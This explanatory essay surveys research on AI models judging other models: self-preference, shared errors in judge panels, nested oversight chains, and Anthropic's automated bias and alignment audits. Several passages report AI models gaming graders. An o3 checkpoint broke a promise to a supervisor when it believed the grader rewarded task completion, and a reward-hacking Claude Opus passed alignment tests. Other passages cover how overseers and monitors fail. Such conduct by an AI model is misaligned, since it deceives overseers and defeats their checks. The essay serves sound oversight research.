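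Qwen's texts won 56.3% of comparisons on average across the four judges, so its *b* is 0.063. Its own judge gave it 62.0%, which leaves 0.057 for *g*. Yi's texts won 44.0% on average and 49.7% with its own judge, so its *b* is −0.060 and its *g* is also 0.057. The two judges favour their own texts equally, although Qwen's looked very biased and Yi's looked fair.

The obvious measure mixes *b* with *g*. A judge's four shares must average 0.5, so if it gives its own family *b* + *g* more than that, it gives each of the other three (*b* + *g*)/3 less on average. The difference is

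4/3 × (*b* + *g*).

Awuni and colleagues instead compared the first column with the third, holding the family fixed and changing the judge. For any one family, the four judges' values of *g* add up to zero, so the other three average −*g*/3. The family's merit cancels, and the difference is

4/3 × *g*.

On this corrected measure, all four judges favoured their own families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a well-known ranking of language models, though the two figures measure different things.

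The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The effect stayed at 6.6 points when the researchers repeated part of the work with smaller judges running at higher numerical precision, but it fell to 3.7 when they left out the Qwen judge.

The judges were also unreliable. In 55% of cases, a judge chose a different winner when the same two texts appeared in the opposite order. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate this high, because a judge that picks its preferred text with probability *p* each time will reverse itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Some of the judges must have been influenced by the order. Awuni and colleagues treated reversed verdicts as ties, which cancels the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those cases, so the 6.7-point estimate may be too low.

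### Favouritism that looks like quality

The corrected measure controls for the quality of the model family's work, but it has the same limitation as the basketball study. A positive *g* doesn't show whether the Qwen judge rates Qwen too highly or the other judges don't rate it highly enough.

The equation is even less help with a bias that all the judges share. Suppose every judge likes long texts, Qwen writes the longest ones, and this earns Qwen an extra five percentage points from each judge. Its *b* rises by 0.05 and its *g* doesn't change. A reader would conclude that Qwen writes better and that the judges' favouritism hasn't changed. But *b* is the sum of a family's quality and the bias all the judges share in its favour, and more data from the same judges can't separate the two. This limit applies whenever judges are compared without an answer key, including on the doctors' questions.

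Length is a plausible cause there. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after adjusting for who wrote it. Longer answers may contain more of what a doctor needs, or the judges may simply favour length. Ansari and colleagues cite another medical experiment in which long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions, so useful detail can't explain those scores.

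Human verdicts might separate quality from shared bias, provided people don't have that bias too. Awuni and colleagues asked three people trained in language research to judge 400 of the pairs without knowing who wrote them. The researchers discarded one person's verdicts under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a modest kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

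When the researchers added these verdicts to their statistical model, family preference did not shrink. This makes it less likely that the preference only reflects quality, but the two people often disagreed, so their verdicts could reveal only fairly large differences in quality. The AI judges matched the human verdict on 57% of the pairs where both people agreed; always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42%. Even if *b* mostly measured quality as the AI judges see it, it would be a poor guide to quality as these two people saw it.

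### Text that the judge finds predictable

A judge can favour text from its own model family without recognising where the text came from. Researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge from the probability the judge assigns to each piece of it. Awuni and colleagues did this with the first 400 characters of each text. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each piece of text from their own family as to each piece from other families.

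Adding predictability to the statistical model then reduced the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. Judges may therefore be favouring text that resembles what they would have written. This would help explain why hiding the authors' names made so little difference on the doctors' questions, because the style was unchanged.

The 61% isn't necessarily the share of favouritism that predictability causes, because something else might make a family's texts both more predictable to its judge and more appealing to it. For example, models from one family may have learned the same idea of a good answer. Testing for this would require texts of equal quality that differ in predictability.

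### Blind tests that find no self-preference

Not every blind test finds that judges favour their own work. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports an experiment in which one of four judges assessed its own summaries and scored them within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus. The judges disagreed far more about a model that wasn't on the panel, which one judge rated about 14 points above the consensus and another rated about 12 below. Because only one model judged its own work, the test could have missed a small preference.

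Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed a more thorough test in which no judge could favour its own phrasing, because none of the models had written the text being judged. Ten models received a list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model behind them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

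Once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, eight of the ten judges had an average self-preference of 0.003 points, which is practically zero. Including the other two raised the average to 0.18 points. Those two had given almost everything one of two neighbouring scores, and a judge that doesn't mark anyone down will seem to favour itself if other judges rate its work poorly. Before the researchers allowed for quality and strictness, seven of the ten judges seemed to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own more than a point higher than other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

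Dropping judges after seeing their scores can produce any answer the researcher wants, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten with a method that allows self-preference to differ between judges. They again found no clear self-preference on average, but the judges varied a good deal, so an average near zero doesn't show that each one was fair.

Chae's selections contained no prose by any of the models, so this result is compatible with those of Awuni and Ansari if self-preference is mostly a preference for a certain kind of prose. But it is evidence against the broader idea that a judge favours whatever choices it would have made itself.

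### Telling a judge whose work it is

The same judges were far from neutral once Chae and colleagues told them whose work they were judging. Each test pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The researchers showed the judge each selection twice, described once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the descriptions were false.

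Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when the selections were described as their own than when the same selections were described as another model's. Who had actually made the selections had no detectable effect on the scores. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their blind scores, six raised their scores for work described as their own and lowered them for work described as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work described as its own but hardly changed the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work described as another model's but hardly changed those for work described as its own.

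As in the experiment with arbitrators, the researchers controlled the label, so it must have caused the difference. When they repeated the test with short research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility, so the effect isn't simple favouritism.

These labels had a clear effect, whereas the models' names had almost none on the doctors' questions. A judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer may not connect the name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The difference could also come from the tasks, since Ansari's judges ranked eight answers side by side and Chae's scored one selection at a time. None of these studies tested both kinds of label on the same task, so either explanation could be right. Developers often ask a model to criticise and improve "your" draft, which is the kind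 of wording that shifted the scores.

### Wrong answers by somebody else

When questions have checkable answers, researchers can tell which model was right without relying on other judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The models that were better at the tasks were also better judges of them, and most of their preference for their own answers was deserved. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models being compared had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own solution.

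However, the same model chose its own solution in 86% of the cases where it was wrong and the other model was right. Both figures can be true if the model is usually right. For example, a model that is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons and always chooses its own solution will judge correctly 96% of the time, but it will be wrong in all four cases where a check was needed.

Stronger models tended to stand by their own mistakes more often than weaker models did. This could be self-preference, or the few problems a strong model gets wrong could be the ones that mislead it most, so that it would accept the same mistake from any source.

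Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated self-preference from poor judgement. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how often it still chose that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an inferior one from another model and measured again. A judge that chooses the two inferior answers equally often is poor at judging those questions but doesn't favour itself. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

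They reran four earlier experiments this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods disappeared, and half the results were no longer statistically significant. They attribute the part that disappeared to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The 2024 study's finding on news summaries did not hold up in the rerun. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

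The remaining 10% was spread unevenly. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems 54% of the time and other models' wrong solutions 34% of the time, though on only 20 problems. Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar gap of 23 points on multiple-choice questions. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. Most of the models in this study are much older and weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so it is risky to assume that 90% of the preference on the doctors' questions would disappear too.

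The method also requires knowing which answer is worse. Mathematics and programming tasks have answer keys. For the news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5, with instructions they had tested against a small set of human verdicts. For other open-ended tasks, they used a majority vote of three models. They warn that these AI verdicts may also be biased. The most striking reversal, on the news summaries, therefore depends on the verdicts of a single AI judge.

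The two sides also define self-preference somewhat differently. One definition is rating one's own work higher than it deserves, which covers any model that gets a question wrong and then approves its wrong answer, whatever the reason. Roytburg and colleagues count only approval that the model wouldn't give to anybody else's wrong answer. If a hospital lets a model check its own advice, the model may approve bad advice either because it favours its own work or because it finds the question hard. Replacing the judge with an unrelated model removes the first cause, but won't help with the second if the new judge finds the question just as hard.

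A judge may favour its own work less if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that doing so made models less likely to stand by their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues compared the effect with that on other models' wrong answers and found it inconsistent, with self-preference rising in some of the Qwen models.

### An experiment that could decide between them

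Ansari and Awuni gave the same answer to different judges, while Roytburg had the same judge assess answers by different authors. A decisive experiment would vary both the judge and the author, using questions that have known correct answers and are hard enough that the strongest current models get some wrong.

For each question that a judge gets wrong, the researchers would ask it to compare a correct answer with its own wrong answer and, separately, with another model's answer containing the same mistake. Other judges that had made the same mistake would make the same comparisons. In half the trials, an unrelated model would first rewrite all the answers in one style. The researchers would also randomly label each wrong answer as the judge's own or another model's, or leave it unlabelled.

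If uncertainty explains nearly all of the apparent self-preference, a judge will choose its own wrong answer no more often than another model's version of the same mistake. If judges favour familiar prose, they will choose their own version more often, but not when both versions are in the same style. If a judge favours whichever version is described as its own, even when the description is false, it is responding to what it has been told about the author.

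The doctors' questions have no answer key, so the doctors' own ranking would have to serve as one. If the doctors rank GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near second place, Sol was right about its own work and the seven other judges were wrong. Doctors may also favour longer answers, so the researchers should include some answers padded to twice their length with nothing useful added. If doctors and models both rank the padded versions higher, they share a bias that their agreement would otherwise have hidden.

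## Panels of AI judges and chains of AI overseers

A model that judges only other models' work can't favour its own, but it still has its other biases. Developers who want more protection can have a panel of judges vote, or they can arrange judges in a chain in which each one oversees the next. In both cases, the extra judges help only if they catch errors that the others miss.

### What a vote is worth when errors coincide

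Suppose three judges are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose that in a random half of the cases all three give the same verdict for the same reason, and are still right 80% of the time. They judge the other half independently, as before. The majority's accuracy falls to

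0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 0.848.

In the first half of the cases, the judges all give the same answer, so voting adds nothing. A panel of a thousand such judges would get nearly all of the second half right, but its overall accuracy would still be only 90%.

Statisticians describe this loss with an *effective panel size*, the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally steady. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the effective size is

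*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the example, *r* is 0.5, so the three judges count as 1.5 independent judges. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/*r*, which here is 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about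 94%.

Some pairs may be hard for everyone. Kohli tried to allow for this by sorting the pairs according to how much the 100 people had disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer sorting. The correction can't cover pairs that people find easy and models find misleading. A panel of models is most dangerous on these pairs, because its members may all agree on the wrong answer. When the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

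Five judges supplied 90% of the effective votes that nine did, so adding more helped little. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's estimated accuracy recovered little, because changing a judge's weight doesn't change its mistakes.

Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data for online shops. The panel's effective size was only about 2.6, but it did better than any single member. On two of Kohli's other sets of questions, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. But a developer needs an answer key to find out which judge is best, and without one, using a panel at least avoids the risk of choosing the worst.

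### Where the shared mistakes come from

When two models are both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two large collections of test results. Among 71 models in one collection, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models in the other, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

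Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But this alone doesn't explain why some pairs of models give the same wrong answer far more often than other pairs. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. These features and the models' accuracy together explained between 34% and 62% of the variation. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

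Choosing judges from different developers does not reliably make them independent. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. A developer choosing a panel would do better to measure the judges' correlations on a sample with known answers than to rely on company names.

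More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so the study corrected for this. Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they actually match in 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, a simple measure of similarity gives them 0.5. The study's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. More accurate models were more similar by this measure, even when different companies had made them.

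Mistakes in answer keys could account for part of the trend. Very good models will all be marked wrong on those questions for answering them correctly, and as models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Goel and colleagues checked a related possibility, that the strongest models fail only the hardest questions, and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. All these models date from before February 2025. Errors still coincided in the 2026 panels, but those panels weren't designed to test whether the correlation keeps rising with ability.

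Shared errors also distort a single judge's scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it had also made. It underrated better models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, so family preference may be one case of a wider preference for similar models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

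### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Developers often take agreement among AI judges as a sign that the judges are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (June 2026), using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated the same 1,182 answers on three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between ratings for pairs of AI judges, pairs of people, and mixed pairs.

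| Criterion | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer invents facts | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer does the task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

If the AI judges and the people were all rating the same quality, and each rater's errors were independent, the last column should equal the square root of the product of the other two. For acceptable language that would be about 0.36, but the actual figure was 0.21. The AI judges must have agreed partly about something the people weren't responding to, or the people about something the judges missed. The gap was smaller for doing the task, which raters could check against explicit requirements. There the expected figure was 0.50 and the actual one 0.42.

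Mukherjee and colleagues also identified a common mistake in such comparisons. Researchers often compare an AI judge with the average of several people's ratings, but compare people with one another individually. An average is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to match. With this method, the AI judges would have scored 0.52 on doing the task and appeared to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

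Averaging the ratings of more AI judges brought the result closer to the judges' common view rather than to the human one. In a second set of answers, about health, training models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but brought their ratings only slightly closer to people's. These results don't prove that the people were right, since three human raters can share a bias too, and a person may overlook an invented fact that a model notices. But a developer can't learn what people think of an answer by checking whether more models agree about it.

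### A jury that had the answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, published in November, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of AI judges the reference answers, so not knowing the answers could not explain any errors the judges shared. The jury consisted of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. They assessed other models' analyses of whether a piece of computer code had a security flaw. The judges saw the code, the model's reasoning, its conclusion and the reference answer, then voted on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect.

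On one model's analyses, the jury's label matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. The results for the other two models were also below that baseline. The jury erred toward leniency. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had found incorrect, it labelled only four incorrect. It used "partially correct" more than twice as often as people did. In one case it unanimously accepted an analysis that described a flaw the program couldn't have, because the functions that measured and copied a piece of text all stopped at the same character.

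Li and colleagues tried stricter instructions that required the jury to quote evidence from the code. The jury then rated almost nothing as correct, so its bias had changed direction. An independent human expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the first reviewer (a kappa of 0.56). The jury's agreement with either reviewer was about 0.15, so the material was sufficient for a person to do much better.

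The study doesn't show that the jury failed because one company had made all its members. Testing that would require a second jury of equally able models from different companies, and Kohli's results suggest it might not do much better. The sample is also small, with at most 59 analyses from each model. Still, a reference answer isn't enough if the judge can't tell whether a long argument fits it.

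### Judges of judges

The other way to add a judge is to have it evaluate the first judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early experiment from Meta and two American universities, used one model, Llama-3-8B, in three roles. The model wrote several answers to each question, scored them out of five, and then compared pairs of its own judgements to decide which was better. The researchers trained it to produce more answers like the ones it had scored highly and more judgements like the ones it had preferred.

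The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares its answers with those of a stronger model, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds of training. Without the third level, it reached 35.5%. So a model can improve somewhat by judging its own judgements, at least as measured by GPT-4, which took no part in the training.

But the top level also developed a bias. When two judgements gave an answer different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of this training, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers then stopped training the judge and continued training on the answers alone. The third level could not detect the upward drift in scores because it compared the judgements only with each other.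 Human rankings of the answers could have revealed the drift. When the researchers compared the model's scores with such rankings, agreement rose at first, but the improvement didn't last through the later rounds.

### When a chain of overseers helps

Researchers hope that chains can solve the harder problem of supervising a system more capable than any trusted judge. In *nested oversight*, a trusted weak system oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early version from 2018, called recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences help train more capable ones.

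Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out how likely such a chain is to succeed. They treat each link as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rate both sides as chess players are rated. If the overseer's rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if its rating equals its opponent's, and about a 91% chance if its rating is 400 points higher. The rating depends on both general ability and the contest, because some contests favour the overseer even when both sides are equally able. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every link, so its chance of success is the product of the overseer's chances of winning at each link.

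A made-up case illustrates the effect of adding links. The final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer, and each link covers an equal share of that gap. The overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally able opponent in one contest, because checking there is much easier than deceiving, and no advantage in the other.

| Links in the chain | Success with the advantage | Success without it |
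|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 87% | 0.03% |

If the overseer has the advantage, shorter steps make each link much safer, until there are so many links that their small risks add up. Without that advantage, the overseer is the weaker side at every link and will probably lose at each new one.

Engels and colleagues measured real models in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue and must pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a fault that another model planted in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain a fictional AI in a simulated company. The researchers then calculated the success rate of the best possible chain when the final system was 400 points more able than the first overseer.

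| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. In three of the games, overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did, so longer chains became worthwhile as the gap in ability grew. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, and beyond a certain gap a single link was best.

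These percentages are rough guides at most. The researchers measured single contests between models available in early 2025 and multiplied the results, without running a whole chain. The opponents were models told to play that role rather than systems with aims of their own. The links may also affect one another, which Engels and colleagues note could make a chain's errors accumulate or shrink.

A chain of overseers helps only if checking is easier than doing at every link, by enough to make up for the overseer's lesser ability. Someone who couldn't find the factors of 8,633 can still confirm that they are 89 and 97 by multiplying them. But there is no such quick check for a research plan that would take ten years to show results, and an overseer who couldn't have written the plan may be unable to tell whether it is any good.

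### Something outside the chain

Even if a chain of overseers wins every contest, it is only as trustworthy as its first overseer. Engels and colleagues assume that the first overseer is trustworthy. If it has an unnoticed bias, it may approve a second overseer with the same bias, which will then approve a third. An overseer that relies on tests avoids the logical obstacle to proving that a successor with the same logic is safe, but it needs a source for those tests. At least one overseer must therefore depend on something outside the chain, such as an experiment, a program that runs the code, or a person who knows the subject.

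Goel and colleagues' training experiments give a modest reason for optimism. They trained small models on particular tasks, then used the small models' answers to train larger ones. The larger models were right 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors, so they hadn't simply copied their supervisors' mistakes. They gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed more. This benefit may shrink if stronger models are becoming more alike.

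In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared the value of giving a judge outside material with the value of using a better judge. They asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, whether statements written by language models contained errors. Without the source documents, the judges' accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With the documents, even the worst judge scored 77.5%, and the best scored 79.5%. In one case, a model told a user that the source documents didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer passed it all three times, but when given the documents, it found the price range in the first one.

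The damage was greater when a model acted on the verdicts. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. Its revised answers met 70% when it followed the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, 87% when it was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of its failures. So an overseer in a chain can be worse than no overseer if it lacks the relevant facts. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they recorded in advance failed, but the effect of the source was large and held for all three judges.

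### Whether a judge stays independent

A panel or chain that works today may stop working if training changes its members. Models learn partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do the task well or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards good work.

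Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its users or developers. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain programming style and that the users or developers preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preferences first.

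The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions saved at different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The preference changed much less when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and developers.

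They found a larger effect when they tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the public version of o3, but they do show that a model's good behaviour can depend on what its grader rewards. If such a model became an overseer, its fairness in tests might also depend on what it believed the tests rewarded.

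Højmark and colleagues didn't test these versions as judges, so we don't know whether their verdicts would shift in the same way. To find out, researchers could teach two copies of a judge opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then check both copies' verdicts on the same cases against an answer key. A panel of identical copies couldn't replace this test, because they would all have the same beliefs about the grader.

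## How AI companies use their models to assess their models

AI companies often use their existing models to help decide whether a new model is fair and safe enough to release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two such assessments. It had Claude grade six models from five companies for political bias, and it has Claude audit new versions of Claude for deception, cheating and other misconduct.

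### Grading answers to political questions

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes sending the six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposite political sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Comparing the two responses can expose a bias even if nobody knows the ideal answer.

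Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether both answers in a pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points should score badly.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
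| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Sonnet ranked itself fourth, so it wasn't blatantly favouring its own answers, although another judge might have ranked it lower. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal.

The comparison was uneven because the Claude models answered with their usual system prompt, which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, can make an appreciable difference.

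The company automated the grading because its earlier manual version took too much labour to cover thousands of requests. OpenAI had published a similar test the month before, which also used one of its own models as the grader.

### How far the graders agreed

To check Sonnet's grades, Anthropic had two other models grade a sample of the answers. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

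The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs passed. The six scores in the table average about 90%. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

of them. On this rough estimate, Sonnet and GPT-5 got a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for the models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between Sonnet and Opus, and 0.86 between Sonnet and GPT-5. The two Claude graders also agreed more closely on how often models refused to answer and how often they acknowledged opposing views. With only six models to score, one outlier such as Llama can greatly affect these correlations.

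Llama's answers also divided the graders most. In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, staff who read the disputed answers found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, perhaps saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was much more persuasive. Sonnet failed such pairs. Part of the gap may be technical, since Anthropic had the probabilities Sonnet gave to each possible grade but only GPT-5's written grades, so it couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both.

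Sonnet's stricter reading seems better to me, because a user who asks for an argument is helped less by a remark about complexity than by the argument. But this is an opinion about what the test should measure, and no answer key can settle it. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

### Consistent grades by a disputed standard

Agreement among the graders is good evidence that they apply the written criteria consistently, but much weaker evidence that the criteria are neutral. The criteria reward presenting similarly strong evidence on both sides, so an accurate model may lose marks when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but this test doesn't score accuracy.

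The choice of topics matters too. Nearly all of them come from current American politics, and each pair counts equally, no matter how much voters care about the issue.

The grader may also share the political assumptions of the models it grades. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude models to have traits such as answering in a way that wouldn't let anyone identify the model as conservative or liberal. A grader with this training has probably learned the company's idea of balance, so a high mark for another Claude model may show that the training worked without showing that the idea is right. GPT-5 had different training, which makes it a better check. But if Claude and GPT-5 both regard one party's vocabulary as neutral, both will pass answers that the other party's voters find loaded.

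People from both parties could grade the same pairs without knowing which model wrote them. If both groups called a pair balanced, that judgment wouldn't depend on one party's idea of neutrality. If they disagreed, the result would be harder to interpret, because partisans often see a balanced account as slanted against them, as both sides did with the television reports from Beirut. Anthropic has published its requests and grading instructions, so anyone can run this test, change the criteria or use another grader.

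### Claude as investigator and judge

A *system card* is a technical report that a developer publishes about a new model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. One part assesses the model's *alignment*, or how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends.

Much of this assessment comes from an automated audit. An investigator model works from about 2,100 scenarios, in which it plays the users, supplies documents and tools, and tries to provoke misconduct. A judge model then reads each session and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model it tested. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, was both the judge and one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

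The audit rated Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 judged all three models, as seems to be the case, it rated its own conduct the worst. Unfavourable self-assessments are the most informative, so this is some evidence that the judge wasn't biased in its own favour.

This comparison doesn't rule out a bias towards Claude models in general, because it includes only Claude models. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, but if the judge overlooks a fault that all these models share, every score improves and the ranking stays the same.

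Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit. For example, its scenarios may be unrealistic, and it has limited coverage of very long tasks, groups of AI agents and languages other than English. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, adds that the audit is automated and used Mythos 5 both to talk to the AI under investigation and to judge the conversation. Mowshowitz considers these problems "fundamentally unfixable".

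Mowshowitz's best evidence is a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, which is called *reward hacking*. It still passed the company's automated alignment tests, and its overall score improved slightly. Anthropic already knew the model cheated, so the passing result was wrong. Mowshowitz concludes that automated scores can sometimes reveal serious problems but can't by themselves establish that there are none. That seems right, though a single failure can't tell us how often the tests miss such models.

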